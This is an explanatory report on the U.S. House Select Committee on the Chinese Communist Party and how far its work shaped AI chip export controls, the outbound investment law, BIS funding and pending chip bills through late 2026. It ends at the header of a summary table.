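# The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party: its record on AI and chip policy

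## What the committee is and how it can affect law without writing bills

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also called the Select Committee on China, is a panel of the U.S. House of Representatives. Its longer official title gives its subject as "Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party". The committee investigates China's economic, technological and military challenge to the United States and recommends responses. The House created it in January 2023, just after Republicans took control of the chamber. AI and the advanced chips it runs on became one of the committee's main subjects.

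The committee cannot amend a bill or send one to the House floor. Its chip proposals can become law or Commerce Department rules only through others, who usually share a claim to the credit.

### The founding resolution

The House voted 365 to 65 to create the committee on January 10, 2023. All 219 Republicans who voted supported it, and Democrats split 146 to 65, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 10, 2023* (2023). The Jerusalem Post reported in *New US House creates committee focused on competing with China* that some of the 65 feared a Republican-led panel would be too partisan. They had some reason to worry, because on the same day the House set up another investigative panel, on the "weaponization" of the federal government, with no Democratic votes.

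The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023) states that the committee "shall not have legislative jurisdiction and shall have no authority to take legislative action". Legislative jurisdiction is a committee's power to receive bills on a subject, amend them and report them to the full chamber. The committee's "sole authority" is to investigate and submit policy recommendations. The House otherwise gave it roughly the powers of a standing committee, a permanent panel that handles bills. It also told the committee to deliver its policy recommendations to the relevant standing committees by the end of 2023, and any legislative proposal within 30 days of adopting it.

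A select committee of this kind expires with the Congress that created it, so the House renewed this one on January 3, 2025, in one clause of its rules package, *H. Res. 5* (2025). The mandate changed in tone, from investigating the "status" of the Chinese Communist Party's progress and its competition with the United States to making recommendations on "countering" the party's threats. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) compares the two versions and confirms that the committee still had no legislative authority. It has up to 24 members, 11 of whom the Speaker appoints in consultation with the minority leader.

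Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the committee until he left Congress in April 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, succeeded him. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the first ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, and Ro Khanna of California took over in January 2026. Democrats won the House in the November 2026 midterms and will decide in January 2027 whether the committee continues. Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the likely next chairman of House Foreign Affairs, wants to bring the select committee under that committee.

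### Who holds the power over chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its regulations include the Commerce Control List, a catalog of items that need a license for some destinations. A license permits an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS also publishes its policies for judging license applications, such as a "presumption of denial" for the most sensitive ones. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which suppliers may not send controlled American goods without a license.

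Neither list is a ban. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licenses worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, according to Mayer Brown's (2024) summary of a review that House Foreign Affairs published in December 2023. Both companies were on the Entity List or joined it in that period. The dollar figures overstate trade, because a license sets a ceiling on what a company may ship and many go partly unused. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS denied only 8 percent of applications to supply listed Chinese companies. Much of the argument over chip policy is therefore about how BIS uses its discretion, which Congress can narrow only through a few committees.

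House Foreign Affairs and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over export controls. A bill such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would put limits on AI chip sales into statute, needs their approval or a way to bypass them. The two Armed Services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. It nearly always passes, so members try to attach measures that would fail on their own. The Appropriations committees write the yearly laws that give agencies money to spend. Because funding is separate, Congress can use the NDAA to order BIS to police chip smuggling and then fail to fund the officers. Enforcement abroad is already limited. Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS* notes that an agreement with Beijing allows BIS one full-time export control officer in China.

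### The routes open to the committee

Krishnamoorthi said in Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* that the committee works with the committees that have jurisdiction over an issue and tries to raise the issue's profile until somebody acts on it.

The committee's simplest and probably most useful way to affect law is through its members, who also sit on other committees. The House exempted service on it from the usual cap on committee assignments, so nobody has to give up a seat to join. Moolenaar sits on Appropriations and Khanna on Armed Services. When Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, joined in June 2026, Khanna cited his experience on Ways and Means, Foreign Affairs and Armed Services (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Statement on Rep. Tom Suozzi Appointment*, 2026). Any member can introduce a bill under their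 own name, so what people call "the committee's bills" are, strictly, its members' bills. The House then refers each bill to a standing committee, where another member of the China committee may hold a seat and argue for it.

The NDAA offers another way in, and it has several gates:

1. Each chamber's Armed Services committee drafts a version, and its own members can amend the draft.
2. Other House members can file floor amendments, but the Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, picks the ones that get a vote.
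3. Negotiators from both chambers settle on a single text. A provision that only one chamber passed can vanish here. By custom the negotiators also consult the committees with jurisdiction, so Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking can still block an export-control measure.

The committee's reports feed this process. It adopted its first two in May 2023 by unanimous voice vote, and Courthouse News described them as packages of recommendations without the force of law. Roll Call reported that much of one of the early reports, "Ten for Taiwan", still went into the NDAA for fiscal 2024, including recommendations on joint training with Taiwanese forces and on the backlog of arms sales to Taipei.

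The committee can put pressure on agencies and companies directly through letters, hearings and subpoenas. A letter can't compel anyone to act, but one signed by both parties warns an agency that it has no support from either side of the committee. Not every letter is bipartisan. In August 2026 Khanna wrote alone to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had no permanent head and had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese AI models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Hearings can lead to more letters. In September, after a hearing on a binding U.S.-China agreement about catastrophic AI risks, Khanna's office (2026) said he was pressing leading Chinese AI companies.

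The committee's more forceful tool is the subpoena, which the chair can issue without a vote under the *Rules of the Select Committee*. If the recipient refuses to comply, the committee must ask the full House to hold that person in contempt. Even when no subpoena is issued, the threat of one adds pressure to comply with document requests, as in the committee's inquiry into Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips.

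Party leaders can speed up all of this. The Speaker decides what reaches the floor, and both the Speaker and the minority leader are ex officio members of the committee, without votes. In March 2024, Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi and others introduced a bill to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. With party leaders' help, it cleared a standing committee and passed the House in about a week. Speaker Mike Johnson then put a modified version into a national security spending package, which President Biden signed in April.

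On November 23, 2026, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, asked for "ironclad" export-control legislation in the NDAA. Parks (2026), in *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*, ties the appeal to Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's chief executive. The committee shares Jeffries's cause, but his support does not prove that the committee persuaded him.

### One recommendation, followed through

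On December 12, 2023, the committee adopted nearly 150 recommendations for resetting economic relations with China, by its own account "on an overwhelmingly bipartisan basis" (*Select Committee Adopts Proposal to Reset Economic Relationship*, 2023). Several concerned chips. The committee wanted more staff and technology for BIS, import duties on older types of Chinese chips, an end to licenses for Huawei, and limits on Chinese customers' use of powerful computing through American cloud services.

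Experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the report line by line in the center's *Noteworthy* (2024) and gave it mixed reviews. Emily Kilcrease agreed with the report about the problem with older chips but doubted that tariffs would solve it. She also pointed out that the proposed full review of everything outside the control lists would include pencils and toothbrushes. Tim Fist called the cloud proposal balanced and observed that its customer-identity checks closely matched those in a recent White House order on AI.

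The recommendation on subsidiaries is the easiest to trace. An Entity List restriction applied only to the organization BIS named, so a subsidiary with a different legal name could often keep buying and could pass the goods to its parent. The committee asked Congress to extend the license requirement to subsidiaries, and wanted any new BIS funding to come with a fix for this "subsidiary loophole". The next step under the founding resolution was to send the proposal to House Foreign Affairs, the standing committee in charge of export controls.

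Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had published his own review of BIS five days earlier, on December 7 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). Baker McKenzie traces his plans for the review to October 2022, before the China committee existed. According to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, McCaul wanted BIS to copy the Treasury's "50 percent rule", under which sanctions on a company automatically apply to the companies it majority-owns.

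BIS adopted a 50 percent rule in September 2025, under President Trump, without needing a new statute. It suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The recommendation was policy for a few weeks, but it is hard to say that the December 2023 report was the reason.

### Four questions for judging influence

Cases like this one call for something better than a comparison of the committee's wish list with later law. Four questions help.

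Publication dates can help show whether the committee proposed a measure first, but they are weak evidence when two panels publish five days apart and may have listened to the same experts. Much of the committee's agenda is also older than the committee. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Applauds Creation of House Select Committee on China* (2023), McCaul welcomed the committee as a continuation of work that the House China Task Force had begun.

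Finding out who was responsible for the text means identifying who sponsored the amendment, approved it in a standing committee and defended it in the final negotiation, or who at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted the rule. Congressional records usually show this for bills, but they are much less help when a paragraph first appears in the negotiated text of a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

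The committee readily claims credit for policy changes, and some people outside it credit it with influence too. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Achievements in the 118th Congress*, Moolenaar attributed to its work the Pentagon's bar on two Chinese battery makers and export restrictions on a Chinese drone company. Praise from others is better evidence, but some of them also have an interest in the committee. Rob Wittman, who praised "Ten for Taiwan" to Roll Call, was a senior Republican on Armed Services who also sat on the China committee. Rush Doshi, a former Biden White House official, and Michael Wessel are further removed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, they write that it gave others in Congress a "jump start" on limits on American investment in China,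 but they were arguing for its renewal. Charles Hutzler, a journalist with no such stake, wrote in ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) that its scrutiny had put Wall Street and Silicon Valley on notice about their Chinese investments.

**Would it probably have happened anyway?** The answer is always a judgment, because nobody can observe how the years since 2023 would have gone without the committee. Yes is more likely if the agency was already drafting the measure or a powerful chairman wanted the same thing. No is more likely if a proposal had sat idle for years and moved soon after the committee took it up.

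The committee has a weak claim to credit for the subsidiary rule. McCaul's review called for the change first, BIS wrote the text, and the Treasury had already supplied a working model. At best, the committee can claim to have added Democratic support. McCaul's review went out in a Republican chairman's name, and five days later Democrats on the committee joined Republicans in asking for the same change.

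## What became law: investment limits, AI security rules and the export-control budget

The committee has a stronger claim to credit for the outbound investment law, which Congress enacted in December 2025 as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2026. Outbound investment limits restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies or make investors report it. They fill a gap left by export controls. Those controls can stop an American company from selling advanced chips to a Chinese AI developer, but until January 2025 little stopped an American fund from buying a stake in that developer and advising its managers.

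### The venture capital report

On February 8, 2024, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi released *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the committee's investigation of five American venture capital firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. (Moolenaar later dated it to April.) The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) said that the firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies working on critical technologies, and that many of these companies were aiding China's military or its surveillance of citizens. One of them, Intellifusion, made facial recognition technology used in Xinjiang. The committee also objected to Sequoia spending more than $1 billion to help ByteDance expand overseas.

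The two leaders recommended limiting investment in any company that the U.S. government had sanctioned or flagged for ties to the Chinese military, forced labor or genocide. They also recommended limits on whole sectors of technology, going further than the White House already had. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *New China Committee Report Documents American VC Firms Investing Billions* reproduces both recommendations. McCaul, whose House Foreign Affairs Committee had a say in the matter, praised the investigation the next day in his committee's *McCaul Supports China Select Committee Report on U.S. Companies* (2024).

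The idea of limiting outbound investment was much older than the committee's report. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) traces the effort back to 2016. Congress considered limits in 2018, while it was tightening the rules on foreign investment in the United States, but weakened or dropped them, partly under pressure from business. In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to set up a program covering chips, quantum technology and AI. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2024 NDAA required reporting of some investments, but negotiators removed the requirement (Congressional Research Service, 2024) before the committee published its findings.

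### Why the 2024 talks failed

By 2024 most of the members involved agreed that some American money should stay out of China, but they disagreed about how to pick the targets. One House bill would have restricted investment by type of technology, much as Biden's order did. Another, from Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, would have sanctioned named companies. Patrick McHenry, the chairman of House Financial Services, also preferred sanctions, and his committee's jurisdiction gave him considerable influence over the negotiations. With a list, investors know exactly which companies to avoid, but a Chinese developer can stay off it for years or set up a new company. Restrictions by technology would cover the new company too, but every investor would have to work out what a target does.

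Negotiators left the investment limits out of the fiscal 2025 defense bill and put a compromise version in a stopgap spending bill in December 2024. Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked the spending bill, mostly for its size and cost, and House leaders replaced it with a short one without the limits. Some Democrats accused Musk of protecting Tesla's business in China. But the replacement dropped most of the original bill's more than 1,500 pages, so the removal of the limits is weak evidence that anyone singled them out.

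### How the investment law works

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, is Title LXXXV of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. It puts Biden's outbound investment program into statute, with changes. The Treasury enforces that program, which took effect on January 2, 2025.

Under that program, an American investor must check whether the target has the specified ties to China and is developing a covered technology. The rules cover equity purchases and some loans, joint ventures, new facilities in China and stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest there. Publicly traded shares are exempt, as are some passive stakes in funds, including those of $2 million or less. If no exemption applies, the rules either prohibit the deal or require the investor to notify the Treasury, depending on how sensitive the technology is.

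The Treasury does not review each deal in advance, unlike the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the interagency panel that reviews some foreign purchases of American businesses. The Treasury can void a prohibited deal afterward or force the investor to sell.

The act widens the program in several ways, which the Congressional Research Service sets out:

- It adds high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to chips, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury still decides which specific products in each field the rules cover.
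- It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong and Macau.
- It may reach companies that are "subject to direction or control" by Chinese entities or Communist Party members, as well as companies in which such owners hold at least half.
- It lets the Treasury cover further kinds of transactions that contribute to a listed country's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, after consulting Congress and the public.

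None of this took effect when the law was signed. The existing rules stay in place until the Treasury writes new ones, which are due by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury must also give investors a way to ask confidentially whether a planned deal is prohibited, as Latham & Watkins explains.

The act is weaker than an outright investment ban. It authorizes the Treasury to prohibit transactions but does not require it to, according to a Debevoise alert that *Outbound Investment* (2025) summarizes. A future administration could therefore keep the reporting requirement and drop most of the prohibitions. The act does give a statutory basis to a program that a president could previously have ended by revoking an order, but its provisions expire after seven years.

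Congress also authorized, but did not require, the president to sanction companies with ties to China that do significant business in China's defense or surveillance sectors. This part resembles the approach that Barr and McHenry had favored, so the final law combines the two methods that had competed in 2024. The law also addresses both of the committee's recommendations, though one only weakly. The committee had wanted to limit investment in every company the government had flagged for certain abuses, but for Chinese companies on other agencies' lists, the act requires only an annual assessment and report to Congress.

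Funding for enforcement is also uncertain. The act authorizes $150 million a year for the Treasury for two years, and Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) notes that the panel on inbound investment had only about $45 million in fiscal 2025. But Congress still has to appropriate the money.

### Who carried it

On December 10, 2025, the day the House passed the bill, Moolenaar counted the investment limits among the committee's "major victories" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Select Committee Victories Pass the House In the NDAA*, 2025). He said the committee's venture capital report had documented the problem. He also thanked many others for the limits and a biotechnology measure in the same bill, including Barr, Speaker Johnson and Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican.

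Credit for the law is hard to divide between the two House panels because Barr, who worked on it, was a senior member of Financial Services and had joined the China committee in 2023. The Senate effort had little to do with the House committee. Cornyn had pushed for limits on outbound investment for years. On December 17, 2025, the day before Trump signed the NDAA, the Senate referred a stand-alone version to its Banking Committee. BillTrack50 lists its sponsors as Cornyn, Catherine Cortez Masto, Tim Scott, Dan Sullivan and Elizabeth Warren. Scott chaired the Banking Committee and Warren was its senior Democrat, so both leaders of the panel most able to block the measure in the Senate supported it.

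Some of the act's text came from the Treasury. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) compares the act's definitions with the department's 2024 rule and finds that nearly all the updates to the bill seem designed to match the rule. The Biden administration had therefore already set up the program and defined many of the terms the act uses. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it was reviewing whether the program's controls were strong enough, and Moolenaar presented the new limits as part of Trump's own investment policy.

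Working together, the committee's Democrats and Republicans identified the companies and dollar amounts involved in a problem that other members of Congress had been working on for years. Doshi and Wessel call this a "jump start," which is generous but defensible. The report's publication does not explain why the law passed in 2025, because the report had already been out for ten months when the 2024 compromise collapsed. By the next December, McHenry had retired from Congress and the White House now supported the limits. Congress would probably have passed something similar without the committee, though perhaps later and with less support among House Republicans.

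### Smaller AI and chip provisions

Most of the other AI and chip provisions in these years' defense bills control what the Pentagon buys. Starting in June 2026, section 805 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA bars it from contracting with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, which includes SMIC. Section 853 of the fiscal 2025 act bars it from buying semiconductor products from companies that supply such products to Huawei. The committee had asked in December 2023 for an end to export licenses for sales to Huawei, and section 853 discourages the same sales by putting suppliers' Pentagon business at risk. But Congress was using federal purchasing against Chinese chipmakers before the committee existed. Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 act, enacted in December 2022, will bar federal agencies, beginning in December 2027, from buying certain products with chips from SMIC and two other Chinese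 companies.

The fiscal 2026 act deals more directly with AI. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to keep the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. In June 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had backed a wider bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies generally. The committee did campaign for such limits, but the Pentagon had little need of its warning. In January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's rise to fame, the Navy had already told its personnel not to use it.

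Moolenaar's list of victories also includes requirements to protect advanced American AI systems and data centers from foreign espionage, through which a foreign government could steal a finished model and avoid the cost of training one. He gives no section number, but the closest match is probably section 1513, under which the Pentagon must write security requirements for the AI it acquires and apply them to its contractors. Section 1513 is a purchasing rule, so it places no duty on an AI company that does no work for the Pentagon.

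The committee's claim is hard to test. Moolenaar says he and the committee's Republican members "championed" the provisions on his list, which could mean anything from writing an amendment to speaking in favor of one. The list also omits the defeat of the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators had dropped from the same bill.

### The TikTok law

The committee's best-known success, the TikTok law, went through Congress outside the NDAA. It gave ByteDance until January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The bill was introduced less than a month after the committee's venture capital report criticized Sequoia's investment in ByteDance, and House Energy and Commerce approved it 50 to 0 two days later. Trump had already tried to force a sale by executive order in 2020, and the Biden administration gave technical help with the bill's text.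 But earlier TikTok bills had stalled, and this one moved as soon as the committee's leaders took it up, so it is the clearest case of a law that probably would not have passed when it did without them. They had less influence on what followed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while his administration arranged a deal for the American business.

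### Money for export enforcement

Congress did raise the BIS budget after the committee's recommendations of December 2023, but not for another two years.

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2023 CJS Appropriations* and its later overviews for fiscal 2024 through 2027. The last two House figures are from the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The House and Senate columns show early versions of each bill, before the two chambers agreed on a final sum.

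**BIS funding, in millions of dollars**

| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 199.5 | 191.4 | 199.6 | 191.0 |
| 2024 | 222.4 | 191.0 | 191.0 | 191.0 |
| 2025 | 223.4 | 186.7 | 206.0 | 191.0 |
| 2026 | 303.0 | 303.0 | 211.0 | 235.0 |
| 2027 | 450.0 | 450.0 | none by end of May 2026 | none by end of May 2026 |

In December 2022, before the select committee existed, Congress raised the bureau's budget to $191 million for 2023, from a regular budget of $141 million the year before. The budget then stayed flat for three years while the bureau's work on AI chips grew. In July 2024, seven months after the select committee had asked for more staff, House appropriators proposed a small cut. Senate appropriators wanted $206 million, including $50 million in emergency money. In March 2025, Congress kept the budget at $191 million for the rest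 of the fiscal year.

Even the flat figure may overstate the bureau's funding, because it includes $20 million of emergency money for 2025 that BIS could use only if the president agreed there was an emergency. Trump agreed for only part of the emergency money in the bill that funds Commerce, but the Congressional Research Service counts all of it.

The new administration requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026. It wanted to cut the Commerce Department as a whole by 13 percent, so BIS was clearly a priority. House appropriators matched the request. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025) reported that the Senate committee proposed $211 million and urged BIS to reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips. The final sum, set in January 2026, was $235 million, which was 23 percent more than the year before but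 well under half of the increase the administration had wanted.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* says the increase is meant to enforce export controls and keep sensitive technologies from foreign adversaries. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* gives a similar reason, presents the increase as part of President Trump's agenda, and doesn't mention the China committee.

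For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million, nearly twice as much. The increase would pay for 290 export enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Lutnick told House appropriators in April that the agents would keep chips from reaching China and bring in enough fines to cover their cost. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, argued for the request before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. It would raise the enforcement unit's budget by 147 percent and pay for a larger presence overseas, according to an automated summary of the hearing by Govly (2026). BIS needs officers abroad to visit the warehouses and data centers that buyers name on export forms.

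House appropriators approved the full amount on May 13 in a bill that passed their committee 32 to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate had not acted on its version by the end of May, according to fedbudgetguy's tracker, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

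The pattern in the table is evidence against a large role for the committee. Under Republican control, House appropriators gave BIS less than Biden requested both times and exactly what Trump requested both times. The committee's recommendation made no visible difference to the amount in 2024. Moolenaar has a seat on Appropriations and could have argued for the money there. The committee's warnings about smuggled chips may also have helped persuade the Commerce Department to request it. The budget documents contain no direct evidence of either, and the department may have had its own reasons for wanting more agents.

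## Chip export bills from 2025 to the December 2026 defense bill

More agents can help BIS catch smugglers, but they can't stop sales that the Commerce Department has approved. From 2025 on, members of Congress tried to limit those sales by statute and to close several related gaps. None of the six main bills had become law by December 4, 2026. Three of them, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, were close to becoming law because congressional leaders had agreed to put them in the fiscal 2027 NDAA, though that bill's final text had not yet appeared.

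### The GAIN AI Act and its defeat

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act when American companies faced long waits for advanced chips. The bill required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before selling to China and other rival countries, and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). In October 2025 the Senate included it in a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments to its fiscal 2026 defense bill.

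Nvidia opposed it. According to Baker Botts' *America First for AI Chips*, opponents doubted that Americans faced a serious shortage and warned that strict controls would drive foreign partners to other suppliers, while supporters argued that each chip sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use.

Negotiators dropped the measure from the final bill in December. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) attributes the decision to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Banks, who opposed Nvidia on the measure, later estimated that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him. The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far more powerful chip than those it had previously been allowed to sell there.

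### AI OVERWATCH and the model of arms sales

The next attempt was the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875), introduced by Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It would give Congress a role in chip exports like the one it has in arms sales. The version his committee approved on January 21, 2026, divides advanced chips into two tiers.

The lower tier includes the H200 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Before licensing a sale to China or another "country of concern", the Commerce Department would have to give the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days' notice. Congress could then pass a joint resolution to block the sale. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the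 1970s, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam still sees value in the procedure because it forces an administration to defend controversial sales in public.

Under the upper tier, Commerce would have to refuse every license for chips more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's top Blackwell models, with no waiver. It would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that met the lower tier's processing thresholds. Nvidia had designed an earlier chip, the H20, to fall just below the limits then in force, and this clause would stop the company from doing so again.

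Besides setting up its two tiers, the January version would have canceled existing licenses for these chips and blocked new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. It would also have made it easier for trusted American cloud companies to export chips to allies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Barr, one of the two opponents, did not explain his vote. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, worried that congressional review would delay chip production and said Congress "is not a good regulator". Meeks, the senior Democrat, would have preferred a ban on H200 sales but supported the compromise.

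David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, endorsed a claim on social media that the bill tied the president's hands. He preferred making Chinese developers depend on American chips to giving Huawei a protected market. Mast replied that he was building on Trump's own restrictions on the best chips, and that the administration had given technical help with the revised text. So even in January, the White House did not wholly oppose the bill.

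About a dozen conservative influencers also attacked the bill within two days of each other, some in nearly identical words. Mast blamed Nvidia and its "paid minions". Khawam recounts evidence that somebody coordinated the posts, but nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for them.

Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30. It would require Commerce to certify that a sale to an adversary would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action. The requirement keeps some of the GAIN AI Act's purpose but puts the duty on the department instead of the chipmaker.

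### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

The China committee did more of the groundwork on chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of sales by the leading equipment makers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The report found that China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among the equipment makers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

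The $38 billion includes services as well as machines, although the committee's later report also calls it China's total spending on foreign chipmaking equipment. Most of the sales were legal, so the figure mainly reflects what the controls allowed rather than smuggling. Chinese companies were also stockpiling in 2024, so that year's spending is a poor guide to their normal demand.

So much trade was legal because many equipment controls applied only to certain Chinese factories. For example, China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China. By contrast, the Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of all of China since 2019. Once a machine is in China, American officials need Beijing's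 permission to check where it is, and Chinese security officers escort them on these checks.

The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) would apply controls on the most important tools to all of China. The State and Commerce Departments would first ask allies to adopt matching rules. If an ally refused, the United States would restrict that ally's companies itself. It could use a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology, or a limit on American content.

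Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, leads the Senate bill with fellow Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version by mid-July 2026. There is stronger evidence that the China committee influenced this bill than that it influenced the AI OVERWATCH Act, because the committee's investigation came before the bill and identified the gap it would close. But others also pressed for tighter equipment controls, and the China committee's members needed other committees to advance the bill.

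### The April 2026 investigation

On April 16, 2026, the committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, which covers chips, equipment and the copying of American AI models. The committee's announcement, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), recommends the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act on cloud access and the SCALE Act on chip sales. The full report also recommends the Chip Security Act.

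Some of the report concerns lawful purchases. The committee cited reports that more than 400,000 H200 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. That figure now looks too high, at least for the first months. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and by December the company had stopped selling the licensed chips.

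Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to import. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips through a cloud company in Malaysia. Because the chips never entered China, the ordinary ban on exporting them there did not apply.

The evidence in the smuggling cases is firmer. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. They alleged at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, with payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China instead of the stated buyers. The committee also reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made nearly three million components for a Chinese design company, which diverted them to Huawei.

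Another finding concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The committee accused Chinese companies of distilling American models through "industrial-scale fraud" and wanted the government to treat this as industrial espionage. Although the report's title uses the word "steal", the committee acknowledged that some of the conduct it described exploits gaps in the law instead of clearly breaking it.

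The report probably did little to start the chip bills it supported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act three months earlier and the Chip Security Act in March. Much of the report's evidence came from court cases and journalists. Its main contribution was to gather these cases in one place and match them to bills.

### Tracking chips, renting them and the chairman's own bill

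The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported advanced chips are. Exporters would have to tell the government if chips had gone to the wrong place or somebody had tampered with them. One possible method is to time how fast a chip responds to a trusted server, because a chip in Shanghai can't respond to a server in Singapore as quickly as a nearby chip can.

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate bill, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Chip security language filed with the House Rules Committee would have given the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

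Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026. It would let BIS control the use of chips over the internet as it controls exports. BIS could then require a license before a cloud company in Malaysia rented restricted chips to a Chinese developer. The China committee argued that BIS could already do some of this and that the bill would make doing so simpler.

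Moolenaar introduced his own bill, the SCALE Act, in April. It would bar American companies from selling China a chip unless Chinese companies made a comparable one in large numbers, so the limit would rise as Chinese manufacturing improved. This would avoid fixed thresholds, which become outdated, but it would also make sales depend on estimates of Chinese production, which Chinese companies have an incentive to obscure.

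**The six bills as of December 4, 2026**

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Progress | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
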